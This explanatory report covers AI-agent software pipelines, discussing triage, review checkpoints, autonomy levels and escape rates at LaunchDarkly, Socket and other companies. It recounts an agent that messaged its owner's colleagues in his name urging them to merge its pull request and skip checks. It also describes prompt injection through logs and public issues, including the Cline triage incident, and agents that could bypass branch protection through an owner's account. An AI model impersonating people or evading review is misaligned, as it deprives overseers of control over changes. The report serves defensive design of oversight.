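# Software pipelines run by AI agents: triage, code changes, review, deployment and rollback

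## From coding assistants to pipelines run by agents

A software pipeline is the series of steps that carries a change to a program from the first sign of a problem to the computers that serve users. Long before language models, companies automated much of it, using scripts to compile the program, run its tests and install the result. People still worked out what had gone wrong, wrote the fix, judged whether it was good enough and chose what to do when it was not. Software teams now give some of that work to AI, and in a few companies a change can reach the live system before any person has read it.

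The shift from coding assistants to pipelines run by agents came in two stages. A coding assistant is a model that helps one programmer, who directs each task and decides what to keep. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools to read files, run commands and open changes. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), a review of 92 studies, makes a similar distinction between assistants, which answer prompts, and agentic systems, which can cover whole phases of development. In a delegated pipeline, agents carry work from one stage to the next without a person starting each step.

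Every change made with a coding assistant involves at least one person, because someone has to request it and someone has to accept it. A pipeline run by agents doesn't guarantee this, because people see a change only at the points where the pipeline is designed to involve them. The placement of those points therefore matters a great deal, as does how easily the team can undo a bad change that gets through.

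### One bug, with a coding assistant

Suppose an online shop offering 10% off has a bug. Its code rounds the discounted price of each item, while the payment company rounds only the discounted total. For three items at £3.35 each, the shop calculates £9.06 and the payment company £9.05, so the payment company refuses the charge. When the share of failed payments passes a limit, monitoring software alerts the engineer on call.

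She begins with triage, which means working out what is broken, how badly, and who should deal with it. She pastes the error messages into her assistant, which suggests several causes, and she recognises the rounding one. She asks for a fix, keeps most of it, and asks for a test that simulates buying three items at £3.35. Then she opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that goes through checks and review before it is merged, meaning accepted into the shared codebase. (Meta calls a pull request a diff, and its engineers "land" a diff rather than merge it.) Continuous integration, or CI, builds the program and runs the tests automatically on every proposed change. The tests pass, a colleague reads the code and approves it, and she merges the change.

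The fix reaches customers only through deployment, the installation of a new version on the systems that serve users. The shop starts with a canary release, which sends a small share of traffic, say 5%, to the new version and compares it with the old one. The team may also have put the new rounding code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of installed code on or off without a new deployment. The team can then decide separately when to install the code and when to let customers use it, and can reverse the second decision in seconds.

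Suppose the canary does worse than the old version because payments in yen, a currency without decimals, now fail. The team needs both a rollback, which returns the running system to an earlier version, and a revert, which undoes the merged change in the codebase. People often confuse the two. A rollback stops the failures quickly, but unless the team also reverts the change, the next deployment installs the faulty code again. If the team only reverts, customers stay on the faulty version until somebody deploys. Neither step refunds customers. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a practitioner's essay, lists other changes that cannot be undone, including sent emails, dropped database columns and mobile app releases.

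### The same bug, with agents at each stage

In a delegated pipeline, the alert goes to a triage agent, which searches the logs, lists the changes merged that morning and writes a diagnosis in a ticket. The ticket triggers a second agent, which edits the code, writes a test and opens a pull request. If CI fails, this agent reads the output and tries again. A third agent reviews the result. This split between a planner, an executor and a reviewer is the dominant design in the studies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues collected. If the company's rules allow it, the pull request merges without human approval and the canary release begins. A fixed rule or another agent triggers a rollback if the release's metrics worsen. The engineer on call may learn of the incident from a summary the next morning.

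Companies already sell much of this. Vercel, which hosts web applications, describes agents that write code, open a pull request, check a preview and ship to production without human intervention. But when its own system investigates a fault in production, a person still approves the repair. Microsoft's *DevOps Playbook for the Agentic Era* (2026) similarly assigns agents to detect anomalies, propose fixes and run repairs that people have approved in advance, while people make the rollback decisions.

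An established company has to build a lot before agents can run its pipeline. In *Prompt to Prod*, a June 2026 talk, Andrew Swerdlow described an attempt at Roblox, the gaming platform, to go from a written prompt to a live experiment on the company's homepage with no human intervention. His team counted 18 points at which a person had to do something, many of them in tools that agents could not operate. Connecting the tools took four weeks. The team then found that it lacked adequate tests and had no automatic rollback or revert for these changes. Swerdlow argued that the hard part had little to do with AI. When an audience member asked whether code now went to production at Roblox without a human looking at it, he said that this was true of "a small subset" of changes, mainly homepage changes and experiments.

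### What is different when several agents take over

In a pipeline run by agents, an alert, a timer or another agent's ticket can start work without a person requesting it. A programmer who asks an assistant to fix a rounding error knows why she wants the fix and will notice if she gets something else, but when an alert starts the work, nobody has that knowledge.

One agent's output also becomes the next one's input, so mistakes are passed on. Suppose the triage agent misreads the shop's logs and blames a slow connection to the payment company. The second agent then writes code that retries failed payments, which would be sensible if the diagnosis were right. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, give a subtler case. A shop splits the order status "cancelled" in two, so that orders which ran out of time become "expired". One agent changes the server while another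 changes the client software, and they work from different versions of the definition. Each change is correct for the version its agent used, but the system as a whole is wrong. Reading logs also creates a security risk, because a shop's logs often contain text that customers typed. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *From Assistance to Agency*, warn that somebody could craft log messages or error outputs to steer an agent that reads them.

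A coding assistant's suggestion has no effect until a programmer acts on it, but an agent in a pipeline needs permission to open changes, run commands and perhaps deploy. It often inherits the permissions of the person who set it up. Swerdlow described a friend at an AI laboratory who left an agent to work on a ticket overnight. The agent messaged the friend's colleagues under his name, asked them to merge its pull request and told them they could skip the checks. Roblox responded to such cases with isolated environments, permissions that expire when the task ends, and separate identities for agents, so that an audit can tell an agent's message from a person's.

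The last difference is the volume of changes. Swerdlow said the changes in the repositories he works in are "more than any human can really grok and review", and concluded that a company producing ten times the code cannot keep requiring a person to review all of it. Wang and Liu describe the same imbalance more generally, saying that a company can multiply execution by paying for more computing, but that judgement, verification and the acceptance of risk do not multiply with it. They would slow the delegation of new changes as the backlog of unverified ones grows, which is less drastic than giving up full human review. Swerdlow's conclusion follows only for a team that has already decided it wants ten times the output.

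### Where a person can still step in

A checkpoint is a point where a person can stop or change what the agents are doing. The five common kinds differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

Requiring approval before each change is the strictest form of oversight, because nothing goes ahead without it. It can prevent any harm that an attentive reviewer would recognise from the material shown. It does little against faults that aren't visible in the code, such as a conflict with another company's rounding rule. It also becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, because a reviewer with sixty changes to approve in a morning is likely to approve them all without checking each one carefully. Waiting for approval also delays every change, including urgent repairs.

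A veto window reverses the default by letting an approved action take effect after a delay unless a person cancels it. It stops only actions that somebody notices in time, so a one-hour window that opens at 3 a.m. is effectively useless unless someone is on duty.

Deferred review is human review of a change after it has been merged. It can help people remove faults sooner and keep them familiar with code they did not write, but it cannot keep faults out of the codebase, or away from customers if the change is deployed immediately. Deferred review works only while the change is easy to revert, and each later change that builds on it makes reverting harder.

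A fourth kind sends only the risky cases to a person. It relies on a risk classifier, a model that labels or scores a change by how likely it is to cause harm. Meta runs one across a very large codebase. Reviewers can focus on the changes where their attention should matter most, but they won't catch a fault in a change that the classifier has wrongly labelled safe. Swerdlow's team began by using a language model to pick out low-risk pull requests for automatic merging. He thought its risk assessments were pretty good but not always right.

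A stop switch halts the agents or turns off the feature they changed. It limits further damage but doesn't repair existing damage, and halting agents midway can leave a job half finished. Someone also has to build the switch beforehand because, as paddo points out, adding one during an outage requires a deployment, which the team is trying to avoid.

All five work only if the agents cannot bypass them. Microsoft's minimum requirements for using agents include branch protection, which means repository settings that block a merge until the required reviews and checks are complete. An instruction in a prompt to wait for approval is much weaker. The overnight messages from Swerdlow's friend's agent show that a custom among colleagues is also much weaker, because a busy colleague who believes a friend is asking may well say yes.

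### How much authority the agents hold

Barnes and colleagues offer the most useful vocabulary for comparing such systems, separating data-plane authority from control-plane authority. Data-plane authority covers local acts within one run of the pipeline, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers the rules of the pipeline itself, such as deployment policies, approval gates and the thresholds that trigger a rollback. A semi-autonomous agent falls between giving advice and rewriting the rules, acting on its own within limits that people have set. In the shop, an advisory agent would point out the rounding error and a semi-autonomous one would open the pull request. An agent with control-plane authority could raise the failure rate at which the canary release stops. Setting that threshold badly would weaken the protection of every later release, while a bad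 patch breaks only one.

Barnes and colleagues examined research prototypes and commercial platforms and found none that let an agent change the control plane without human approval. They also found that safety came almost entirely from controls around the systems (pull requests, permissions, policy gates), and that no system had safety guarantees of its own. They relied on public documentation, some of it marketing, and chose representative systems rather than attempting a full survey. Still, their findings give a baseline for May 2026.

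Barnes and colleagues describe the major platforms as leaving the merge decision to people, but by June Roblox no longer did so for some changes. The company had dropped its rule that every code change needs a human reviewer and lifted a ban on deployments at certain hours. People made both decisions, so they still governed the control plane even as they loosened its rules. Barnes and colleagues worry about this sort of drift, which they call autonomy escalation, in which each extension of an agent's authority looks reasonable by itself but together the extensions move control over releases from people to agents. They also warn that if nobody has settled whether the agent or the engineer on call is in charge during an incident, the two may delay the repair or work against each other.

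*Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind agents' work, grades coding agents on a finer scale.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Applies every change |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approves each step |
| L2 | Edit and hand back the result without approval at each step | Reviews only unverified or contested claims |
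| L3 | Run sub-agents that build on each other's work | Audits samples |
| L4 | Merge and deploy within a policy | Sets the policy and reviews the audit |

Under this scheme, a team grants an agent a level for one class of task at a time, once the agent's test results meet a set standard. The agent automatically loses the level if later results fall short, for instance after a change of model. This would guard against drift, but the scheme is still a proposal. The homepage experiments at Roblox come close to L4. Most of the products that Barnes and colleagues describe are closer to L2, except that people review all of the products' output.

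### Two checks that may amount to one

When people delegate a pipeline to agents, they usually add more automatic checks to make up for the lost human attention. A second check helps only when it catches faults that the first one missed, and its overall success rate does not measure how often it does this.

Suppose the triage agent finds the right cause 90% of the time and, when it does, the coding agent writes a correct fix 85% of the time. A wrong diagnosis always leads to a wrong fix. Then 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of proposals are correct and 23.5% are wrong, even though each agent seems fairly reliable on its own. Tests catch 60% of the wrong proposals, which leaves faulty changes in 9.4% of all proposals. A human or agent reviewer catches half of those, which leaves 4.7%, or 47 out of every 1,000 proposals. Faulty changes that pass every check before merging are called escapes.

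The last step assumes that the reviewer is as good at catching faults that got past the tests as it is at catching faults in general, which may not be true. If the tests catch 60% of faulty changes and the reviewer catches 50%, the number that escape depends on how many faults both miss. When the reviewer catches only faults that the tests would have stopped anyway, the review adds nothing and 94 faulty changes in 1,000 (9.4%) escape. None escape if the reviewer catches everything the tests miss.

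The checks in a delegated pipeline will probably overlap in the errors they miss. In the earlier example, the agent that wrote retries for a rounding error also writes the test, which passes because it only confirms that the code retries. The reviewing agent then finds that the code matches the ticket, but the mistake is in the ticket. Microsoft advises teams to treat tests as potentially biased when the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. Better models don't fully make up for this overlap. If the second agent's success rate rises from 85% to 95% but the overlap is complete, 5.8% of proposals still escape, compared with 4.7% for the weaker agent with independent checks. A team gains more from a check that uses different information. Rerunning the payments that failed would expose the faulty retry fix, and so would a canary release that counts completed payments.

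### How common these pipelines are

The most quoted figure comes from Vercel, which announced in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments to its infrastructure, up from under 3% six months earlier. But as paddo points out in an essay, the count includes previews, which are temporary copies of a site for looking at a change, and agents produce a great many of them. The figure doesn't show how much production traffic runs on agents' work, or how often a person had told the agent to deploy.

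Faros's *AI Engineering Report 2026* used records from 22,000 developers to compare each team's quarters of lowest AI use with its quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged without any review, by person or agent, rose by 31.3%, and the median time in review rose by 441.5%. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. These two incident figures may describe different teams, because Faros required data from only six companies for each metric. On a single set of teams, they would imply that the number of pull requests fell by more than half, but Faros found developers merging 16.2% more. The larger figure is therefore a poor guide to how much riskier a single change has become. The comparison also shows only correlation. Agents reviewed 25% of these pull requests but opened fewer than 1% without a person prompting them. Faros mostly measured programmers using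 powerful tools, an earlier stage than a pipeline delegated to agents.

New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) is based on the opinions of 200 technology managers and executives in the United States, surveyed by Hanover Research. In the survey, 62% said that their teams often ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, 94% rated such code above human code at the time of review, and 78% reported more production incidents. Neither Faros nor New Relic traces individual changes from review, or lack of it, to later failures, so the link between skipped reviews and incidents is plausible but unproven. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Vercel hosts what agents deploy, Faros sells engineering analytics and New Relic sells monitoring.

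Studies of public code on GitHub don't have that interest, and their findings are mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers repositories that hold both human and agent pull requests. Of the agents' pull requests, 71.08% received a review, but only agents took part in 57.63% of those reviews. About 30% of the agents' pull requests therefore have a recorded human review, though maintainers sometimes look without leaving a comment. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, found more human review in more substantial projects, where 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests had no human reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests without review fell steadily over the study period, which may run against the trend Faros reported.

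That last study also found that, among projects that merge some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' pull requests for tests skipped review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. If unreviewed changes turn out to fail less often than reviewed ones, the reason may be that people left the harmless ones unread. This selection effect, in which results differ because the groups compared held different kinds of change, can make almost any policy of light review look safer than it is.

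## Triage at LaunchDarkly: from an alert to a proposed fix

A delegated pipeline starts with a judgement about whether a problem is real and worth fixing. LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags to other software companies, has handed much of that judgement to agents. In the company's September 2026 article *Stories from the Factory Floor*, the engineer Ari Salem describes how three agents take an alert about its own systems to an open pull request "without routine human intervention". This is a vendor's account of its own use, and it ends with an invitation to join a waiting list for LaunchDarkly's AI development tools. But Salem also explains what went wrong, which vendors often leave out.

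### How the loop works

Salem's team receives a steady stream of alerts from Datadog, which monitors its running systems, and Spinnaker, which deploys new versions. An engineer used to read each alert, search the logs, decide whether the problem was real, and then fix it or pass it on. Some alerts also paged the engineer on call.

A triage agent now investigates first. It reads the rule that set off the alert, the logs, the output of any failed deployment and the state of the release, then posts a summary in the alert's chat thread. If it concludes with medium or high confidence that the incident is real and actionable, it also writes a repair plan and opens a ticket in Jira, the company's ticket tracker.

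A second agent, the validator, rechecks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass the problem to a person. Once the validator approves, a third agent makes the change, opens a pull request, looks up who is on call and asks that person for a review. This implementation agent runs on a cheaper model because it only carries out a plan that a stronger model has already checked.

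The loop stops when the agents lack evidence or permission. For example, scheduled browser tests store their screenshots and traces where the agents can't reach them, so triage of those failures ends in "insufficient evidence". The implementation agent can open pull requests only in repositories listed in its configuration, and a plan that involves any other repository stalls. If a fix looks ambiguous or unsafe, or the same problem keeps recurring, the ticket goes to a Waiting column with a comment on what needs checking, and the on-call engineer gets a message.

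Salem doesn't state who merges the pull request. The request for review suggests that the on-call engineer approves it first, but the pull request could be merged without approval unless branch protection requires it.

The handoffs between agents gave the team more trouble than the agents' reasoning. The team first passed work along with emoji reactions in Slack, but these were fragile and impossible to audit, so it switched to tickets. Duplicates were another problem, since an automated system can respond to the same failure many times. The team considered marking tickets that an agent had given up on as "Won't Fix", but Salem writes that this would have silently broken the check for duplicates. Presumably a new alert would have matched the old ticket, and the system would have treated the fault as one that people had already decided to ignore.

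Salem does not report how many alerts were handled, what share were closed as noise, how many fixes engineers accepted, how much time was saved, or how many real problems the triage agent dismissed. The article is a good guide to setting up such a loop but offers almost no evidence of how well the loop works.

### Two errors with different costs

A triage agent can treat a harmless alert as real or dismiss a real one. Suppose the online shop's payments fail for thirty seconds and then recover by themselves, but the agent treats the alert as real. The validator may reject the resulting plan. If it doesn't, the implementation agent writes an unnecessary change and the on-call engineer declines it. The mistake wastes some computing and perhaps ten minutes of an engineer's time, and at least two later steps can catch it.

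Now suppose payments are still failing, but the agent dismisses the alert as a brief slowdown at the payment company. There is no ticket, so the validator never runs and there is no pull request to check. The only trace is a summary in a chat thread, which helps only if somebody reads and doubts it. Payments keep failing until another alert fires or a customer complains.

LaunchDarkly's validator can therefore catch an overconfident repair plan, but not an overconfident decision to dismiss an alert. For now, the pager offers some protection, because the loop starts only after an alert has arrived and the most serious alerts can page an engineer anyway. Salem hopes to have the agents run before the pager and decide whether a rise in errors justifies waking anyone, but a wrong dismissal would then prevent the page as well.

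Anthropic already runs a similar system for its build and test systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an agent compares each alert with written criteria and either pages the on-call engineer or leaves the problem until morning. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Anthropic doesn't report how many alerts should have paged someone but didn't. The 14-minute median excludes them, because an alert that nobody escalates never becomes an incident.

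The closest measurements of wrong dismissals come from computer security, where analysts also sort large numbers of mostly harmless alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity containing a staged attack. Agents received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, and could search the surrounding records. The study tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, and even the best dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. In a separate simulation, reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model closed about 90% of the false alarms but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack.

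Tsegai and colleagues also found that the agents dismissed so many attacks because they often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, when they might have searched in the wrong place. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when they returned something. Asking an agent to review its own conclusion made the results worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

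They then built a system that makes alerts harder to dismiss. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing it. The share of attack alerts dismissed fell to 3.1%, while the share of all alerts sent to human analysts rose to 18.4%, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five earlier approaches.

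The 3.1% is probably optimistic, because Tsegai and colleagues tested the system on the same alerts that had inspired its design, and nearly all the attack alerts came from two detection rules. The 40.4% may overstate how often current agents go wrong, because GPT-4.1 is an old model. Still, the results support LaunchDarkly's use of a separate validator and suggest that the validator should also check some dismissals.

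### Measuring what the agent missed

A team can estimate how many real problems its triage agent dismisses by having engineers investigate a random sample of closed alerts from scratch. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 alerts in a month, opens tickets for 200 and closes the other 800. Engineers confirm that 120 of the tickets describe real problems. They then investigate 100 of the closed alerts and find real problems behind 3 of them.

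A rate of three in 100 suggests about 24 wrong dismissals among the 800 closed alerts. That would bring the total number of real alerts to about 144, of which the agent missed 24, or 17%. The company could still truthfully report that 97% of its closures were correct. Similarly, in the security study, the best of the five approaches missed 40.4% of all attack alerts, yet attacks made up only about 8% of the alerts it dismissed.

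A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Finding three real alerts in it is consistent with about 8 to 68 wrong dismissals in total, which would mean that between 6% and 36% of real alerts were missed. Even a sample with no errors wouldn't rule out 20 or so wrong dismissals. A team can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely, such as where the agent's searches found nothing, and weighting the results to match the full set of closures. The engineers should also reach their own verdict before they read the agent's summary, since a plausible explanation is hard to ignore. At 15 minutes an alert, the sample would take 25 hours a month, which uses up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

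### Agents that sort issue reports

Software projects face a similar problem with issues, which are users' and developers' reports of faults and missing features. The code editor VS Code receives hundreds a day. VS Code (2026) describes an agent that flags likely duplicates with a confidence score, works out which developer should handle each issue and suggests labels.

The best field measurement of this kind of work comes from Next.js, a framework for building websites that Vercel maintains. The project had 2,244 open issues on August 10, 2026. An older rule had closed issues after long inactivity, including some that the maintainers should have kept open. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes an agent that investigated the whole backlog, spending an average of 30 minutes on each issue. The agent read the discussion, searched for related fixes and, where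 necessary, tried to reproduce the bug on current versions. It then gave its evidence and a confidence score for closing the issue. Failing to reproduce a bug wasn't enough by itself to justify closing the issue.

Maintainers reviewed the agent's evidence and made the decisions. By September 4, people had closed 1,462 issues, including 543 that other changes had already fixed and 278 duplicates. Anyone who had opened or commented on an issue could have it reopened within 14 days by giving a reason. Three issues (0.2%) were reopened.

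The result is encouraging, but the 0.2% includes only successful objections, so the true error rate could be higher. Many of the reports were old, and their authors may have stopped following them. Anyone whose issue was closed after August 21 still had time to object, and the total includes some closures from outside the review. Maintainers made the decisions, so the figure is also weak evidence of how the agent would do alone. Counting objections would be even less useful to LaunchDarkly, because a monitoring alert has no author to object.

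Next.js has since begun to let agents close the clearest cases themselves, up to 25 a week. When the first agent's confidence is 80 or higher, a second agent looks for reasons to keep the issue open, and both must agree before it closes. Unlike LaunchDarkly's validator, this second agent checks decisions that would otherwise end all attention to an issue.

Studies of labelling and assignment report impressive figures, but these are of little use for judging how often valid reports are wrongly dismissed. *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,500 issues from 30 projects and achieved 89.84% labelling accuracy, although another language model judged which labels were correct. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) cut the average triage time for a firmware project from around 11 days to about 7 minutes, but speed doesn't show whether the decisions were right. It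 used only 75 reports, 37 of which had a known assignee. Its model has to treat doubtful reports as valid, which is sensible because a wrongly rejected report may get no further attention.

An agent can also fail because nobody has written down the rule it needs. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on simulated customer-support tickets, in which the agent had to set details such as priority and the responsible team. For one part of the test, the researchers deleted decisive clauses from two rules, so the agent should have left the affected details alone or passed the ticket to a person. These undocumented gaps caused severe failures with every model. Across the whole benchmark, though, most failures occurred when the agent already had the rule it needed.

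### Text written by strangers

Anyone with an account can usually file an issue on a public project, so much of what a triage agent reads comes from people it has no reason to trust. An issue can contain instructions meant to steer the agent, as can customers' text in a shop's logs. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is studying as text and can't reliably tell them apart. Next.js sensibly tells its agent to ignore any instructions it finds in issues, but the agent might still follow one.

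The safer course is to limit what the agent could do if it were fooled. An agent that reads public issues, and any process it can influence, should have no access to the credentials used to publish software. In February 2026 an outsider published an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline, as Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow* (2026) links the release to the tool's automated triage of issues.

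Triage agents can work with restricted permissions because they mostly read. At Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, the agent that investigates production alerts has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, and an engineer decides what to do with its findings. The Next.js research agent can't comment, close issues or push code, and a separate automated step closes an issue once the two agents agree. The labelling agent in GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) can connect only to GitHub and a short list of approved addresses, and it gives a reason for each label so that people can correct it.

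The web framework Astro uses separate credentials for reading and writing, according to Phillips in *How we built a software factory*. Its agents reproduce a reported bug, prepare a fix and offer the reporter a preview to try. A pull request opens only after the reporter confirms that the fix works. This is a good check against honest mistakes, because the reporter can test the fix on the project where the bug appeared, but it doesn't protect against a hostile reporter, who would confirm a harmful change.

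Separate permissions also don't make the text that agents read safe. At LaunchDarkly, the triage agent reads logs and writes a plan, and the implementation agent, which can change code, follows that plan. A misleading line in a log could therefore affect the code even if the triage agent can't edit code. The validator rechecks the same evidence and might be misled in the same way. The on-call engineer would then be the last person who could stop the change, provided that the repository requires a review before merging.

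## Socket's software factory: thirty scheduled agents on one codebase

At Socket, a software-security company, about 30 agents maintain a single product. They start on a timer and look for something to do, whereas LaunchDarkly's agents wait for an alert and then pass the work along a fixed chain. Jiang and Lysenko (2026), in *Instant Software Factories*, followed this system for 15 days and a second one at Socket for 17. They were reporting on their own employer's systems, but they tracked what happened to fixes after the merge, which few accounts of this kind do.

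Socket uses "software factory" to mean a repeatable process for the many fixes, tests and releases needed to turn a prototype into a product. The product here is a command-line tool, which developers run by typing commands. It applies security patches to the outside packages that a customer's software depends on, and it has to work with about twenty package managers, the programs that install those packages.

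### Coordination through a shared board

The agents coordinate through GitHub, which serves as a shared board where each agent can read what the others have left and add to it. No central program decides which agent acts next. Issues describe problems and give evidence, pull requests carry the changes, and checks and reviews record the verdicts. Jiang and Lysenko call this arrangement stigmergy, a term from biology for how social insects coordinate by leaving traces that guide other insects.

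The arrangement has precedents. GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* (2026) describes more than 100 automated workflows, most of them used on one repository, including some that monitor the health of the others. Jiang and Lysenko wanted to know whether a factory needs more than timers and a board, and wrote a 1,400-word prompt meant to set one up in any well-tested repository. They haven't evaluated it yet.

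The prompt divides the work among eight roles. Quality-assurance and performance agents look for problems and file issues. Implementation, CI and architecture agents fix them and open pull requests, which review and merge agents check. A manager agent assigns tasks and adjusts models and schedules, but it too runs on a timer and works by writing on the board.

Suppose the online shop set up such a factory. At 9:07 the timer starts an implementation agent with standing instructions but no memory of earlier runs. It reads the board and finds an issue that a quality-assurance agent filed overnight, reporting that payments in yen fail. The agent writes a fix and a test, opens a pull request and exits. Later, a review agent starts and reviews the pull request. If the review is unfavourable, the next implementation agent has to work out what happened from the thread, and an out-of-date note there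 can mislead it.

The process is slow because the prompt is written for Anthropic's scheduled tasks, which can't run on a timer more than once an hour. A change that needs three agents may take most of a morning. Jiang and Lysenko therefore limit the design to tasks that fit in one pull request and can wait an hour. They exclude production deployment.

### The controls around the agents

Jiang and Lysenko treat a governance layer of controls as mandatory, although the agents could coordinate without it. For software that users install, they require by default that a change has passing checks, an independent review of its latest commit (the most recent saved version) and human approval. The review must cover the latest commit because an agent could otherwise add unreviewed code afterwards. The agents must also check a stop switch before every write and ignore any instructions they find in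 the material they read.

Those last two rules work only if the agents follow them. While building the factory, Socket's engineers learned that listing the tools an agent may use didn't enforce its permissions on GitHub, so the setup prompt tests each restriction before it turns on the schedules. According to Anthropic's documentation, a scheduled task acts through its owner's GitHub account, so a branch protection rule that the owner can bypass doesn't block the agent either. An administrator who sets up an agent could therefore give it a way around the checks without meaning to. The tasks do have a pause switch that works whether or not the agent cooperates.

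On day 7 Socket added a merge queue, which lines up changes and tests each one on the codebase with the changes ahead of it already applied. Two changes can pass their tests separately and fail together, and the risk grows when dozens merge every day. The queue rejected 29 failing pull requests from agents and delayed the others by a median of 26 minutes, during a period when daily merges doubled.

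### What the factory produced

Before the agents started, the project merged 2.2 pull requests a day. Afterwards it merged about 35 a day, with a peak of 115 on day 9. This fifteenfold rise is too large to be explained by a busy fortnight, but it measures activity. Of the 541 merged pull requests, 331 closed an issue. Socket introduced the agents gradually over the first 11 days, changed their instructions 16 times, and had no comparable codebase without agents, so the study can't show how much of the rise any part of the design caused. It also can't show whether a team of agents behaves better or worse than one agent would.

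Agents filed 95% of the 704 new issues. Merged pull requests closed 450 of the 704 as fixed, in a median of 46 hours. The number of open issues climbed to 323 while the agents searched for bugs, then fell to about 140 and stayed there as fixes kept pace with new reports.

On one sampled day, the agents cost about $1,200 and the factory merged 69 pull requests, or about $17 per merge. That figure excludes CI computing and the time of the people who approved the changes. The day was also unusually productive. If the agents, which ran on fixed schedules, cost about the same every day, a typical day with 35 merges would cost about $34 per merge.

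By day 17, at least 25 of the 450 fixes (5.6%) had turned out to be faulty, or "escapes". Seventeen broke another case of the same problem, and eight left part of it unrepaired. In the shop, a fix for yen might break payments in Kuwaiti dinars, which have three decimal places, or it might repair purchases but not refunds. Nobody reopened any of the 25 issues, so a team that judged its fixes by counting reopened issues would have missed all 25.

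Bug-hunting agents filed most of the reports of escapes, and 22 of the 25 were identified within a day of the merge. Socket doesn't release each change as soon as it merges, and the median fix waited 3.9 days for a release. That gave the factory time to correct 14 escapes before they shipped. Seven shipped unrepaired, four of them before anybody had reported the fault, and the remaining four escapes presumably hadn't shipped. Nobody designed the wait as a checkpoint, but it kept more faulty fixes from users than any recorded human objection did.

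The 5.6% doesn't show that agents make better fixes than people, even though a study of human fixes found a higher rate. In 2011 Yin, Yuan and colleagues, in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes they sampled from large operating systems were incorrect. Those were repairs to released operating systems, where bugs are often hard to fix, and the faults had already affected users. Jiang and Lysenko, by contrast, counted faults for at most 17 days, in repairs to problems that agents had mostly found themselves.

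Some pull requests fixed several issues at once, with no obvious harm. About 3.9% of the fixes in these pull requests were escapes, compared with 6.6% of fixes that had their own pull request. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), and it could also reflect which issues the agents chose to combine.

### A second factory with a different design

Socket's other system patches vulnerabilities in open-source packages and tests each patch by attacking the package with a known exploit. The agents in the study maintained the harness, the software that runs those tests, because its checks returned no verdict in 28% of reruns. The agents run continuously and share a work list in a database. A scout groups the failures into types of defect, a fixer opens a pull request, a verifier reruns the checks, and a judge rejects any repair that would help only one package, after which a person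 approves the change.

This factory merged 21 fixes for $869, or $41 each, and resolved 21 of 134 defect types. People amended seven of the fixes, and the operators stopped the agents on day 16. When Jiang and Lysenko replayed 14 of the fixed cases, the defect came back in 3 of them (21%).

That is much higher than 5.6%, but the two rates come from different kinds of check. A replay tests every fix in the sample, while the command-line factory learned of a fault only if an agent or a person happened to find it. With just 14 cases, the true rate of recurrence could also be anywhere from about 5% to 51%. The replays give more reason to suspect that the 5.6% is too low than to think the second factory is less reliable. A merged repair to the harness also had no effect until the blocked test runs restarted, and a recovery sweep resumed only 11 of 22.

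### What 502 approvals show

A second person approved 534 of the 541 merged pull requests, so Socket's rule on human approval was almost always followed. But one reviewer approved 502 pull requests without requesting any changes.

That is about 33 approvals a day for 15 days. At ten minutes each, they would have taken five and a half hours a day, weekends included, and the 115 merges on day 9 would have taken 19 hours. Of the agents' merges, 77% changed code that users install, so most weren't trivial edits.

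The record doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless. Checks had also run on these changes and agents had reviewed them, so many may have needed nothing more. The reviewer could have raised problems in conversation, or closed bad pull requests, which would not appear in a count of merged ones. Approving without comment is also common in public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's.

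In the record, the approval step produced no requested change in 502 attempts, while at least 25 faulty fixes got through the process as a whole. A slower reader might have caught some of them, but others may have been visible only to a reviewer who knew how a particular package manager behaves. Socket could measure how many faults its reviewers catch by having a second engineer review a random sample of approved changes afresh, or by planting a few changes with known faults. Without a test like that, 534 out of 541 measures only how often people followed the rule. An approval from a person's account also may not be a person's decision, a problem that *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines.

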